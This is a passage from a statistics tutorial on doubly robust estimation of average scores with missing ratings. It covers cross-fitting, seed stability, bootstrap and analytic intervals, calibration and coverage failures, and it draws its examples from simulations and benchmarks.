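Real learners seldom memorise this completely, but the effect is visible in ordinary data. Karim used a super learner that included a random forest to estimate how inserting a catheter into the right side of the heart affected 30-day mortality in 5,735 critically ill patients. The outcome model's residuals had a root mean square of 0.30 on the patients used to fit it and 0.42 on held-out patients. The average correction was +0.007 with the smaller residuals and +0.014 with the larger ones. When the models were fitted and applied to the same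 patients, AIPW estimated that mortality increased by 3.3 percentage points, close to the plug-in estimate of 2.6. With predictions for held-out patients, AIPW estimated an increase of 4.4 points. The true effect is unknown, so we cannot tell which estimate is closer to it.

A propensity model can also memorise which cases were scored, and the damage from that can be worse.

### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting prevents a model from predicting cases that it has already seen. For an average score, the procedure is:

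1. Divide the cases at random into K folds of about equal size. Keep related cases, such as several answers from one conversation, in the same fold.
2. Set one fold aside. Fit the propensity model to all the cases in the other folds, and the outcome model to the scored cases in them.
3. Use these two models to predict μ̂(X) and π̂(X) for the fold set aside, and compute the contribution ĉ of each case in it.
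4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every fold has had its turn.
5. Average all n contributions to get θ̂, and use their variance to get the standard error.

With 1,000 prompts and five folds, the evaluator makes predictions for the first 200 prompts using models fitted on the other 800, of which raters scored about 400. Every prompt still counts towards the estimate, whereas in simple sample splitting the evaluator fits the models on one part of the data and computes the estimate only on the rest. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) compares several splitting schemes and finds that, in large samples, cross-fitting has the smallest variance and a single split without rotation has the largest.

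Cross-fitting controls the overfitting term because, once the models have been fitted on the other folds, the differences ĉ − c in the remaining fold are independent draws. Their average differs from its expected value by roughly their standard deviation divided by the square root of the fold's size. That standard deviation shrinks towards zero as both models approach the truth, so the overfitting term becomes negligible compared with 1/√n, however complicated the learner is.

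Without cross-fitting, the usual proof needs a Donsker condition, which limits the complexity of the fitted functions. A logistic regression with a few features meets this condition, but a random forest may not. Cross-fitting does not reduce the product term, so the product-rate condition still has to hold.

In the memorisation example, cross-fitting with the true propensities raises the reported standard error from 0.0145 to about 0.035, close to the cross-fitted estimator's actual spread. The correct outcome model would give a standard error of 0.027. The cross-fitted one is larger because the score of one similar prompt is a poor prediction, so a better learner would narrow the interval.

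A super learner uses cross-validation to choose its weights, but it then refits its candidates to all the data it received. Karim and Fu (2026) point out in *When Sample-Splitting Choices Matter in TMLE and AIPW* that this internal cross-validation does not make the final estimator cross-fitted. The evaluator still has to withhold a fold from the whole super learner. Both nuisance models need cross-fitting. In Karim and Fu's simulations with a single random forest and 3,000 cases, AIPW intervals covered the true effect 48% of the time without cross-fitting and 94% with both models cross-fitted.

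When cases come in groups, such as households or conversations, the standard error must account for the grouping. Escanciano and Puerta-Cuartas (2026), in *Locally Robust Inference with Outcomes Predicted by Machine Learning*, recommend forming folds from whole groups and computing the variance from each group's summed terms, so that the number of groups replaces n in the theory. This avoids counting ten ratings of one conversation as ten independent observations.

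A stricter variant, double cross-fitting, trains the propensity model and the outcome model on separate folds so that their errors are less closely related. This leaves less data for each model. In a benchmark of 747 children, Karim trained each model on 249 with double cross-fitting, compared with about 598 with ordinary five-fold cross-fitting. The root mean squared error was 0.72 to 0.74 for double cross-fitting and 0.52 to 0.56 for the other doubly robust estimators. The two schemes also used different numbers of folds, so Karim does not attribute the gap to training size alone.

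### A simulation from Melbourne

The benefit of cross-fitting depends on the learner and the data. In *Causal Machine Learning Methods and Use of Cross-Fitting*, Ellul, Vansteelandt and colleagues (2025) tested it at the University of Melbourne with realistic simulations modelled on a cohort study of whether inflammation at age one affects arterial stiffness at age four. The cohort study had complete data on only 252 children and up to 87 background variables to adjust for. The target was a treatment effect, which is the difference between two averages of the kind discussed here, since each child's outcome is missing for the condition the child did not experience.

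The team created five versions of the problem, with 14 or 87 background variables and with simple or complex relationships among them. They simulated each version with samples of 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 children, generating 2,000 datasets for each of the 20 scenarios. On every dataset they ran AIPW and TMLE without cross-fitting and with 2, 5 and 10 folds. They fitted the nuisance models with a super learner, using either a reduced library of regression methods or a full library that added more flexible algorithms.

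Cross-fitting made little difference to bias but improved the standard errors. Without it, they were too small and the intervals contained the true value too rarely, particularly with the full library. Cross-fitting generally brought coverage closer to 95%. The number of folds mattered much less than whether the analyst used cross-fitting. In small samples, five or ten folds gave slightly less variable estimates than two, probably because each model had more training data. With 87 background variables and larger samples, fewer folds gave slightly better coverage. Five folds is a reasonable default on this evidence, and ten took about twice as much computing.

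AIPW with cross-fitting gave absurd estimates in 2 to 12 datasets per scenario, while TMLE did not. The main comparison excludes these datasets. In one scenario, removing 2 of the 2,000 datasets reduced the average error in AIPW's reported standard error from 87.5% to 4.5%. An evaluator has only one dataset and cannot discard it, although an absurd estimate is easy to notice. When the team analysed the real cohort with all 87 variables, the full library and ten folds, AIPW gave an effect of −3.7 standard deviations, with an interval from −17.2 to 9.8.

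With 87 background variables and cross-fitting, coverage got worse as the sample grew. Ellul and colleagues suggest that the super learner relied more on a penalised regression in small samples, which discarded many variables and kept the estimated propensities moderate. In larger samples it retained more variables, and some propensities moved close to zero. Bias fell, but the standard errors became less accurate, and cross-fitting cannot correct a propensity model that produces extreme weights.

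Cross-fitted intervals can also be too wide. In Karim's benchmark of 747 children with 50 sets of simulated outcomes, AIPW intervals covered the true effect 90% of the time without cross-fitting and 99% with it, and the cross-fitted intervals were about 30% wider. With only 50 sets, the 90% was not clearly below 95%. After the first ten sets, the gap in coverage between the two methods was 27.5 percentage points, three times its final size, so coverage figures from small simulations are unreliable.

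### Random splits and seeds

Cross-fitting assigns cases to folds at random, so the same data can give different estimates. Karim repeated the analysis of heart catheters with 100 different splits. The cross-fitted AIPW estimates ranged from 3.8 to 4.7 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.17. That is small compared with the standard error of about 1.2 points, but it could change whether a borderline result is statistically significant.

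Randomness in the learners can also change the results. Song (2020), in *Stability of Inference Derived from Machine Learning-based Doubly Robust Estimators*, used a variant of TMLE with super learners to analyse two simulated datasets of 200 patients 1,000 times each, changing only the seed that starts the random number generator. In the dataset with a real treatment effect, most runs found it significant at the 5% level, but some p-values were as high as 0.20. The p-values ranged even more widely in the dataset with no effect. Changing only the seed could therefore change the conclusion from strong evidence of an effect to none.

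An analyst can exploit the dependence of results on the random seed. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) describes a statistician who specifies a method in advance, sees no significant effect, and reruns it with new seeds until one appears. Fixing the seed beforehand prevents this, but the result still depends on an arbitrary choice of seed.

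A better remedy is to repeat the whole procedure with S different splits and combine the results. The usual rule takes the median estimate,

θ̃ = median of θ̂₁, …, θ̂_S,

and calculates its variance as

Ṽ = median of V̂ₛ + (θ̂ₛ − θ̃)²,

where V̂ₛ is the squared standard error from split s. The squared distance allows for disagreement between splits, and the median limits the influence of one unlucky split.

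The number of repetitions needed varies. In Karim's data, the running median for cross-fitted AIPW stayed within 0.1 percentage points of its final value from the seventh split, while double cross-fitted AIPW needed 54 splits. Song averaged estimates instead of taking the median and suggests about 40 repetitions for samples of 100 or 500, and five for samples of 1,000. The evaluator should choose the number in advance, because stopping when the estimate looks convenient brings back the original problem.

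Repetition makes the answer more reproducible but not necessarily more accurate. Karim and Fu found that it made several intervals more conservative, whereas Ellul and colleagues found lower coverage after combining splits when they used their reduced library. An alternative is to stabilise the models themselves. *Improving reproducibility* proves that averaging a learner over enough random subsamples makes its predictions almost independent of the seed, and proposes a form of cross-fitting that reuses those subsamples.

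### Undercoverage that remains after cross-fitting

Escanciano and Puerta-Cuartas studied outcomes that a machine-learning model generates, such as a measure of income with the effects of age removed. They separated the two sources of poor coverage, bias and the wrong interval width. They estimated a regression coefficient instead of an average, but their estimator has the same structure as AIPW, with correction terms that remove the first-order effect of errors in the nuisance models.

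Let λ be the standard-error ratio and b the bias divided by the estimates' actual spread. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, then

coverage ≈ Φ(1.96λ − b) − Φ(−1.96λ − b),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With λ = 1 and b = 0, coverage is 95%. A bias of 0.4 standard deviations, where Kang and Schafer's rule of thumb places the start of the trouble, reduces it to 93%. Standard errors that are 10% too small reduce it to 92% even without bias.

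The study simulated 1,000 datasets at each of four sample sizes and used five-fold cross-fitting with boosted decision trees. In the simpler of its two designs, coverage was between 93.4% and 95.2%. The harder design required five nuisance functions, one of which depended on another, and coverage fell short:

| Cases | Standard-error ratio λ | Standardised bias b | Coverage | Predicted coverage if λ were 1 |
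|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.906 | 0.17 | 92.4% | 94.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.915 | 0.00 | 92.4% | 95.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.893 | −0.09 | 91.8% | 94.9% |
| 5,000 | 0.947 | −0.09 | 93.4% | 94.9% |

Bias explains almost none of the shortfall in coverage. Correcting only the width of the intervals would restore coverage to about 95% at every sample size. Escanciano and Puerta-Cuartas think the likely cause is variation from estimating the nuisance functions, which the large-sample variance formula leaves out. The standard-error ratio was closest to 1 in the largest sample, as expected if this is the cause.

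The study also shows that cross-fitting does not replace the correction. In the simpler design, an estimator that treated the cross-fitted predictions as real outcomes, without correction terms, had intervals that covered the true value in 7.8% of datasets with 500 cases. With 5,000 cases, coverage fell to 0.3% because the bias shrank more slowly than the width of the interval.

### Analytic and bootstrap intervals

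The intervals described so far are analytic, meaning they come from a formula. The main alternative is the bootstrap, in which the evaluator draws n cases from the sample with replacement, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The evaluator then uses the standard deviation of the results as the standard error or takes the interval from their percentiles.

The bootstrap can in principle capture the variation that the analytic formula leaves out if it refits the nuisance models on every resample, but this takes much more computing time. A super learner with ten-fold cross-validation fits each candidate algorithm 11 times. With five-fold cross-fitting and 1,000 resamples, the bootstrap therefore requires 55,000 fits per candidate for each nuisance model, whereas the analytic interval needs only the 55 already made for the estimate.

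Resampling with replacement also creates duplicates. If copies of one case land in different folds, a model trains on a case that it later predicts, which reintroduces the overfitting that cross-fitting is meant to prevent. Keeping all copies of a case in the same fold avoids this.

The bootstrap also doesn't generally give valid intervals for a biased estimator, because it measures how much the estimates vary, not how far their centre is from θ. For this reason, Karim omits intervals for plug-in estimates based on flexible learners. However, Tang and Westling (2024), in *Consistency of the bootstrap for asymptotically linear estimators based on machine learning*, give general conditions for valid bootstrap intervals with machine-learned nuisance models and identify settings where the bootstrap works but standard methods fail. Van der Laan and colleagues designed a bootstrap for calibrated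 nuisance models that remains valid in large samples even if only one of the two models is consistent. It avoids estimating the two additional unknown functions that the analytic interval requires in that case.

The analytic interval is the sensible default for a cross-fitted doubly robust estimate with good overlap and a large sample. A bootstrap that refits the models is most useful as a check in smaller samples. If its interval is clearly wider than the analytic one, that suggests the analytic formula leaves out some of the variation.

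## Coverage when one of the two models is wrong

When only one of the two models is correct, the doubly robust estimate still approaches θ as the sample grows, but its confidence interval can contain θ less often than its nominal level. The bias and the standard error both shrink, and if the bias shrinks more slowly, coverage falls even as the estimate improves.

Suppose that in the running example the propensity model assigns 0.5 to every prompt and never improves, while a flexible outcome model gradually learns which prompts are hard. Flexible learners often pull their predictions towards the overall average, so let the outcome model be too low by e on easy prompts and too high by e on hard ones. The bias formula, E[(1 − π/π̂)(μ̂ − μ)], multiplies these errors by 1 − 0.8/0.5 = −0.6 for easy prompts and by 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6 for hard ones. The product is 0.6e for both kinds of prompt, and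 so is the overall bias.

Now let e be 0.02 with 1,000 prompts and shrink like n^(−1/4). The bias shrinks at that rate too, because the propensity model's error contributes nothing to the decline, whereas the standard error shrinks like n^(−1/2). The table assumes that the reported standard error matches the actual spread of the estimates:

| Prompts | Bias | Standard error | Bias ÷ standard error | Coverage |
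|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0120 | 0.0169 | 0.7 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 0.0067 | 0.0053 | 1.3 | 76% |
| 100,000 | 0.0038 | 0.0017 | 2.3 | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0021 | 0.0005 | 4.0 | 2% |

With a million prompts the estimate is off by about 0.002, but the interval extends only 0.001 on either side, so it nearly always misses θ. An error of 0.002 would be harmless in many evaluations, but an evaluator comparing two systems with similar scores could easily draw the wrong conclusion. The same thing can happen when the outcome model stays wrong and a flexible propensity model improves slowly.

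If the evaluator picks the rated cases at random with known probabilities, the propensity error is zero. The outcome model then cannot cause bias, and with cross-fitting the ordinary interval is valid in large samples. When raters or users decide which cases receive scores, the evaluator has to estimate both models, and bias can still make the interval invalid.

### Simple models need a different standard error

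A parametric model, such as a logistic regression, has a fixed form and a small number of coefficients. If the form is right, the errors in the coefficients shrink like n^(−1/2) and are centred near zero. Multiplying them by the error of the other, wrong model, which does not shrink to zero as n grows, therefore adds noise to the estimate but no systematic bias. In large samples the estimates still follow a normal distribution centred on θ, but the usual standard error leaves out the extra noise and can be too small or too large.

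Both mistakes are possible in the running example. If the outcome model predicts the observed success rate of the rated prompts at each difficulty, which is the correct form, and the propensity model assigns 0.5 to every prompt, then the outcome model's errors sum to zero within each difficulty. The estimate therefore equals the plug-in estimate, whose actual standard error is 0.027. The usual formula weights each error by 2 and gives a standard error of 0.017.

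Conversely, suppose the outcome model predicts 0.8 for every prompt and the propensity model uses the observed rating rate at each difficulty. The estimate and its spread are the same as before, but the usual formula now gives 0.030 for the spread.

| Wrong model | Reported standard error | Actual standard error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity: 0.5 for every prompt | 0.017 | 0.027 | 78% |
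| Outcome: 0.8 for every prompt | 0.030 | 0.027 | 97% |

The interval in the second row is too wide because fitted propensities correct for chance variation in how many prompts of each kind are scored. If raters happen to score 110 hard prompts instead of 100, the fitted propensity rises from 0.20 to 0.22, and each of those prompts gets less weight. The usual formula treats the propensities as known, so it leaves out this correction.

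Liu, Kudela and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Estimation and Inference for Longitudinal Win Probabilities with Ordinal Outcomes*, derive a correction that treats the fitting of the models as part of the estimate. It replaces each case's contribution, measured from the estimate, with

ĉᵢ − θ̂ − G A⁻¹ sᵢ.

Here sᵢ is what case i adds to the equations that determine the models' coefficients. A is the rate at which the average of those equations changes with the coefficients, and G is the rate at which the doubly robust estimate changes with them. The product G A⁻¹ sᵢ therefore measures how case i affects the estimate by changing the fitted models. The analyst computes the variance of the corrected contributions and divides it by n, as before.

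When the propensity model assigns 0.5 to every prompt, each rated prompt has a weight of 2. For hard prompts, the only coefficient that matters in the correction is their fitted success rate, and sᵢ is the error Y − μ̂ on a rated hard prompt. Raising the fitted rate by a small amount raises the average prediction by 0.5 times that amount, because half the prompts are hard. It lowers the weighted correction by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 times that amount, because a tenth of all prompts are both hard and rated. So G is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, A is −0.1, and −G/A is 3. Adding 3 to the original weight of 2 gives 5, the correct inverse propensity. The same calculation for easy prompts gives 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is also correct. The standard error becomes 0.027, although the propensity model is still wrong.

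The correction is simpler when the propensity model is parametric, correct and fitted by maximum likelihood. The analyst then needs no derivatives of the outcome model, which can be a flexible learner as long as its predictions converge, even to wrong values. Liu and colleagues prove that the corrected variance is then never larger than the uncorrected one. They find no equivalent shortcut when the outcome model is flexible and the propensity model is wrong, because the lasting propensity error multiplies the outcome model's error, as in the table of falling coverage above.

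### The win-probability simulations

Liu and colleagues (October 2026) compare two treatments when doctors record each patient's condition in ordered categories. They estimate the probability that a randomly chosen patient on one treatment does better than a randomly chosen patient on the other, counting a tie as half. In the simulations, the average of this probability over six visits had a true value of about 0.586. Each scenario had 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 patients each and 1,000 datasets of 5,000 patients each.

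In one scenario the outcome model left out a variable, called X4, that affected both treatment and outcome. The plug-in estimate was too low by 0.142, while AIPW and TMLE had almost no bias because the propensity model was correct. In another, the outcome model was correct but the propensity model assigned 0.2 to every patient. With 5,000 patients and no cross-fitting, the intervals for the average win probability had this coverage:

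| Wrong model | Estimator | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model without X4 | AIPW | 100.0% | 95.3% |
| Outcome model without X4 | TMLE | 99.2% | 95.5% |
| Propensity fixed at 0.2 | AIPW | 99.8% | 94.8% |
| Propensity fixed at 0.2 | TMLE | 99.8% | 94.8% |

An interval that covers the truth 99.8% of the time is roughly 1.6 times as wide as it needs to be, which loses as much precision as discarding more than half the data. Wrong propensities can also make the interval too narrow, as a constant propensity of 0.5 did in the running example. A constant 0.2 would instead give every error a weight of 5, raise the reported standard error to 0.040 and push coverage above 99%.

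Correcting the standard error does not remove bias from the estimate. When Liu and colleagues used a deliberately overfitted decision tree as the outcome model, without cross-fitting, the AIPW and TMLE estimates were too low by more than 0.08, and their corrected confidence intervals never contained the true value. When they cross-fitted the same tree with 5,000 patients, the corrected intervals contained the true value between 94% and 95% of the time.

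Double robustness also failed when both models left out X4. Every estimator then gave about 0.443 instead of 0.586. A value above 0.5 favours the treatment, so the estimates wrongly favoured the alternative. The study did not calculate coverage here, but with 5,000 patients the bias was more than 20 times the spread of the estimates, so an ordinary confidence interval would almost never contain the true value. The bias was the same with 1,000 patients.

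The plug-in, AIPW and TMLE estimates agreed to within about 0.001 because they were all missing the same information, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. An evaluator who gives both nuisance models the same incomplete list of features faces this problem too. If prompt length affects both success and the chance of a rating, leaving it out of X violates the missing-at-random assumption, and no choice of learner can fix that.

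Even with correct models, coverage could be poor when few comparable patients received each treatment. In the scenario with the least overlap and 5,000 patients, cross-fitted AIPW intervals covered the average win probability 95.5% of the time. TMLE intervals covered it only 51% of the time with a separate targeting adjustment in each fold, and 90% with one adjustment for all folds together.

### Two models that are both slightly wrong

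In their 2007 simulation, Kang and Schafer made both models wrong by generating outcomes and response probabilities from four hidden variables and giving the analyst four distorted versions of those variables. Even so, the fitted values from a linear regression for the outcome and a logistic regression for the response each had a correlation of about 0.9 with those from the correct model.

When the sample size increased from 200 to 1,000 units, AIPW's bias went from −5 to −21 and its root mean squared error rose from 13 to 157. Robins and colleagues traced the worst sample in their repetition to the unit mentioned earlier, which had an estimated propensity below 1/17,000 but a true propensity of about 1/39. In that sample, AIPW estimated the population mean as −2,213, when the true value was 210.

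The plug-in estimator did better, but the coverage of its intervals would also have fallen as the sample grew. Kang and Schafer report bias and error but not coverage, which can be approximated from those figures. The plug-in's bias was 18% of the estimate's standard deviation with 200 units and 56% with 1,000, so a nominal 95% interval of the right width would cover the true mean about 95% and 91% of the time, respectively. If the bias stayed at −0.84, its value with 1,000 units, coverage with 10,000 units would be below 60%.

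Robins and colleagues identified two features of the design that favoured regression. The hidden variables explained all but 1/195 of the outcome's variance, and the wrong regression happened to extrapolate well to people who had not responded. In their swapped version, with 1,000 units, the plug-in's mean squared error was 26.6, while those of the doubly robust estimators ranged from 8.9 to 11.5.

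The reply shows which estimator performs best in the swapped design, but the confidence intervals still have poor coverage. The table uses the biases and variances from the repeated simulations with 1,000 units and both models wrong. The last column gives the coverage we would expect if the estimates were normally distributed and the standard error were exactly right. The "best alternative" is a weighted regression that includes the estimated propensity as an extra variable. It had the smallest mean squared error of the doubly robust estimators in both designs.

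| Design | Estimator | Bias | Standard deviation | Implied coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Plug-in | −0.83 | 1.48 | 91% |
| Original | Best alternative | −2.49 | 1.35 | 54% |
| Swapped | Plug-in | 4.97 | 1.38 | 5% |
| Swapped | AIPW | 3.07 | 1.46 | 44% |
| Swapped | Best alternative | 2.64 | 1.40 | 53% |

AIPW is missing from the original design because a few extreme estimates make its distribution far from normal. In the swapped design, the doubly robust estimators are clearly more accurate than the plug-in, but about half of their intervals would miss the true mean.

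Robins and colleagues suggest fitting several propensity models and several outcome models, then computing the doubly robust estimate for every pair. If one of the propensity models is correct, the estimates that use it should agree, apart from noise, whichever outcome model they use. The same holds for a correct outcome model. If no model gives consistent estimates across its pairings, this suggests that none of the models is correct. Consistent estimates are less conclusive, because the comparison may have too little power to detect a wrong model.

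### Removing the bias from flexible learners

Flexible learners avoid the rigid forms that caused problems in Kang and Schafer's design, but their errors shrink too slowly for the parametric correction to work. In *Targeted estimation of nuisance parameters to obtain valid statistical inference* (2014), Mark van der Laan proposed a way to remove most of the resulting bias, and Benkeser and colleagues developed it further in 2017. They aimed for doubly robust inference, in which intervals stay valid when only one model is accurate.

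Consider an accurate outcome model with a wrong propensity model. An equivalent way to write the bias is

bias = E[ R (1/π − 1/π̂)(μ̂ − μ) ],

the average over scored cases of the error in the weight times the error in the predicted score. Take all the scored cases with the same predicted score, and let s(μ̂) be the average weight error among them. Replacing each case's weight error with this group average gives the main part of the bias, E[R s(μ̂)(μ̂ − μ)].

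The evaluator can remove this main part without fixing the propensity model, because observed scores average μ. If the outcome model's errors satisfy

Σ Rᵢ s(μ̂(Xᵢ)) (Yᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ)) = 0,

the main part reduces to sampling noise, which a standard error can account for. When the propensity model is the accurate one, the evaluator needs a matching equation for it, based on r(π̂), the average outcome error among cases with the same estimated propensity.

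The method of van der Laan and Benkeser puts this into practice as an extended form of TMLE:

1. Fit the outcome model and the propensity model.
2. Estimate s and r. Each depends on a single variable, so this is much easier than fitting the original models.
3. Shift the outcome model until its errors satisfy the equation for s and the usual TMLE equation, and shift the propensity model until it satisfies the equation for r.
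4. Re-estimate s and r and repeat the shifts, since each one can disturb the equations that the others had solved. Stop when all the equations hold approximately.
5. Average the updated predictions, and include additional terms for s and r in the standard error.

The evaluator does not have to know which of the two models is accurate. The disadvantages are computing time and having to derive new equations for each new kind of target.

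Dukes, Vansteelandt and Whitney extended the approach to partially linear regression in *On Doubly Robust Inference for Double Machine Learning in Semiparametric Regression*. They warned that such estimators can be irregular when one of the models stays wrong as the sample grows. Coverage still approaches 95% for any fixed population, but there may be no single sample size at which the normal approximation is accurate for all populations very close to it. Lars van der Laan and colleagues later calculated that a change in the population of order 1/√n can shift the centre of the estimates, relative to the standard error, in proportion to how wrong the inconsistent model is. The shift is small when that model is only slightly wrong, so it is still worth fitting both models as well as possible.

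### Calibrating both models

Van der Laan and colleagues showed that s and r don't need to be estimated if the models are calibrated. In a calibrated outcome model, scored cases with a predicted score of 0.7 have an average score of 0.7, and the same holds for every other prediction. The model's errors therefore sum to zero within each group of scored cases that share a prediction. Because s is a function of the prediction, it is constant within each group, so the errors still sum to zero when multiplied by s. The required equation then holds even though s is unknown. The same argument works for the propensity model and r.

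Their method, calibrated debiased machine learning, uses isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases:

1. Use cross-fitting to obtain μ̂ and π̂ for every case.
2. Sort the scored cases by μ̂ and treat each distinct prediction as a block. Wherever a block has a lower average score than the block before it, merge the two, and continue until the averages only rise. Replace each prediction with the average score of its block.
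3. Sort all the cases by π̂ and apply the same procedure to R instead of Y, so that each new propensity is the share of its block that received a score.
4. Compute AIPW with the new predictions and propensities.

The calibration uses all the cases at once, including the scores that enter the final estimate. Cross-fitting keeps its benefit because a non-decreasing function of one variable can fit little of the noise. The calibration adds an error of order n^(−1/3) to each model, which is small enough for the theory to hold.

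In the running example, suppose the outcome model predicts 0.85 for easy prompts and 0.6 for hard ones, and the propensity model assigns 0.5 to all of them. The errors sum to 360 − 340 = 20 on easy prompts and 50 − 60 = −10 on hard ones, so ordinary AIPW gives 0.725 + 2 × 10/1,000 = 0.745. Isotonic regression changes the predictions to 0.9 and 0.5, which brings the estimate to the true value, 0.70, even though the propensities are no more accurate.

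Calibration cannot correct a model that ranks cases wrongly. If the outcome model predicted 0.6 for easy prompts and 0.7 for hard ones, the observed averages would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 as the predictions rose. Isotonic regression cannot fit a decreasing relationship, so it would merge the two groups and predict 0.82 for every prompt. With flat propensities, the estimate would again be 0.82.

### What the calibrated interval requires

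Suppose the outcome model's error shrinks like n^(−a) and the propensity model's like n^(−b). The calibrated method replaces the product-rate condition, a + b > 1/2, with the weaker requirement that the larger of a and b exceed 1/4. An outcome model with a = 0.3 meets this requirement even if b is 0.1 or the propensity model never approaches the truth.

Even one sufficiently accurate model can be hard to get. With ten features and no simplifying structure, standard theory gives an estimation error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/4) only for functions with more than about five derivatives. The task is easier when the function has a simpler structure, such as a score that adds up a separate effect for each feature.

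The method also relies on a condition called partial orthogonality. Calibration removes the part of the bias that depends on the average weight error in each group of equal predictions. The rest depends on how the weight errors and outcome errors vary together within those groups. Partial orthogonality requires this remainder to be at most of the order of the squared outcome error. If the outcome error is 0.01, the remainder should be around 0.0001, which is negligible next to a standard error of 0.005. Without the condition, it could be around 0.01, twice the standard error.

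The condition holds if the average weight error changes gradually with the true score. If two sets of cases share a predicted score but their true scores differ by 0.01, and their average weight errors differ by at most some constant times 0.01, the product is of order 0.01 × 0.01. The condition fails if the weight errors jump between cases with nearly equal true scores, in a pattern that matches the outcome model's remaining mistakes. The evaluator cannot test the condition directly because it involves the unknown μ and π. If the condition fails, the bound on the remaining product is still no worse than the usual one without calibration.

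How to compute the standard error also depends on whether both models approach the truth. If they do, even if one does so slowly, the usual formula works with the calibrated predictions. If one stays wrong, the evaluator needs either extra terms for s and r or the bootstrap for calibrated models mentioned earlier. That bootstrap keeps the fitted learners and repeats only the calibration and the final average on each resample, so it takes much less computation than refitting everything.

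### Coverage in simulations and benchmarks

Van der Laan and colleagues tested the method with one deliberately wrong model, simulating 5,000 datasets at each of several sample sizes between 250 and 10,000. The calibrated estimator had less bias and better coverage than both ordinary AIPW and the extended TMLE of Benkeser and colleagues. Intervals without the extra variance terms covered the truth too often or too rarely depending on which model was wrong, as in the running example.

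A second simulation used flexible learners for both models but made the propensity much harder to learn than the outcome. With 10,000 cases, AIPW and the calibrated estimator performed similarly with a few features. As the number of features rose to 16, AIPW's coverage dropped sharply, while the calibrated estimator's stayed closer to 95%.

The team also ran both methods on standard benchmarks for estimating treatment effects, which combine real background data with outcomes or treatments generated by a computer so that the true effect is known. Both nuisance models were boosted decision trees. The errors in the table are root mean squared errors relative to the average size of the effect:

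| Benchmark | AIPW coverage | Calibrated coverage | AIPW error | Calibrated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIC 2017, setting 18 | 21% | 71% | 1.01 | 0.61 |
| ACIC 2017, setting 20 | 29% | 89% | 2.16 | 1.48 |
| ACIC 2017, setting 22 | 40% | 80% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| ACIC 2017, setting 24 | 30% | 90% | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ACIC 2018, 10,000 cases | 63% | 73% | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| IHDP | 58% | 55% | 0.46 | 0.47 |
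| Lalonde CPS | 14% | 65% | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Lalonde PSID | 48% | 83% | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Twins | 96% | 96% | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Calibration raised coverage on seven of the nine benchmarks, often by a large amount. Coverage reached 95% only on Twins, where AIPW already had valid intervals, and it fell slightly on the infant-health data (IHDP). On the two job-training benchmarks named after Lalonde, coverage rose and the average bias fell, but the estimates became less accurate overall because they varied more. The larger of these two benchmarks has 16,177 people, of whom only 167 received the training. An evaluator with data like these should treat the calibrated interval as an improvement on the ordinary one but still expect it to miss θ more than 5% of the time.

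### Limits without assumptions about structure

Doing better than the ordinary doubly robust estimator requires some assumption about structure, such as partial orthogonality. Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman (2023), in *The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation*, considered an analyst who knows nothing about the functions being estimated except how large the errors of two black-box models might be. Jin and Syrgkanis (2024) studied treatment effects in the same way in *Structure-agnostic Optimality of Doubly Robust Learning for Treatment Effect Estimation*. In this setting, apart from ordinary sampling noise, no estimator can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than the product of the two models' errors, and the doubly robust estimator already achieves that rate.

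To see why, suppose that prompts cover so many topics that no two prompts in the sample share one, and that both nuisance models predict 0.5 for every prompt. In population A, a random half of the topics have a success rate of 0.6 and a rating probability of 0.6, and the other half have 0.4 for both. In population B, every topic has a success rate of 0.52 and a rating probability of 0.5.

In both populations, raters score half the prompts, and 52% of the rated answers are successes. Because no topic appears twice, the evaluator cannot detect that success and rating are correlated in A, and the data from the two populations look exactly alike. Yet θ is 0.50 in A and 0.52 in B. The doubly robust estimate centres on 0.52 in both, so it is correct in B and has a bias of 0.02 in A. This bias is the product of the errors divided by the propensity, 0.1 × 0.1/0.5. An estimator that centred on 0.50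 would be wrong by the same amount in B.

If similar topics had similar success rates, the evaluator could tell A from B by looking at the pattern across prompts on neighbouring topics. Higher-order influence functions, which add correction terms to the doubly robust estimator, rely on this kind of smoothness. Other methods assume that only a few features matter. In each case, the interval is valid only if the method's assumption about the data is true.

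Robins and colleagues describe estimators that remain consistent if any one of a longer list of parametric models is correct, instead of one of two. In exchange, these estimators often converge more slowly than 1/√n, so their intervals are wider. Robins and colleagues regard the extra width as a more accurate measure of what the analyst knows, although as of 2007 nobody had tested these estimators, even in simulations.

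## Overconfident probabilities and extreme weights

A doubly robust estimator divides by the estimated propensity, so underestimating the propensity can cause a far larger error than overestimating it by the same amount. A propensity model is overconfident if its estimates lie too close to 0 or 1. Suppose the model in the running example assigns 0.95 to easy prompts and 0.05 to hard ones, when the true values are 0.8 and 0.2. It still ranks the prompts correctly, and each estimate is off by only 0.15.

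With the flat outcome model, which predicts 0.8 for every prompt, the errors sum to 40 on the 400 rated easy prompts and −30 on the 100 rated hard ones, as before. The correction is now

(40/0.95 − 30/0.05)/1,000 = (42 − 600)/1,000 = −0.56,

and the estimate falls from 0.80 to 0.24. Correct propensities would have brought it to 0.70. Each rated hard prompt has a weight of 20, so the 100 of them represent 2,000 hard prompts in a sample that contains 500.

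An equally large mistake in the other direction does much less harm. If the model assigns 0.65 and 0.35, the correction is (40/0.65 − 30/0.35)/1,000 = −0.02, and the estimate is 0.78.

With the true outcome model, the correction is again zero and the estimate stays at 0.70, but the variance rises. A share π of cases has a score, and the estimator multiplies each scored error by 1/π̂, so the variance of a contribution is

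V = Var(μ(X)) + E[π(X)σ²(X)/π̂(X)²].

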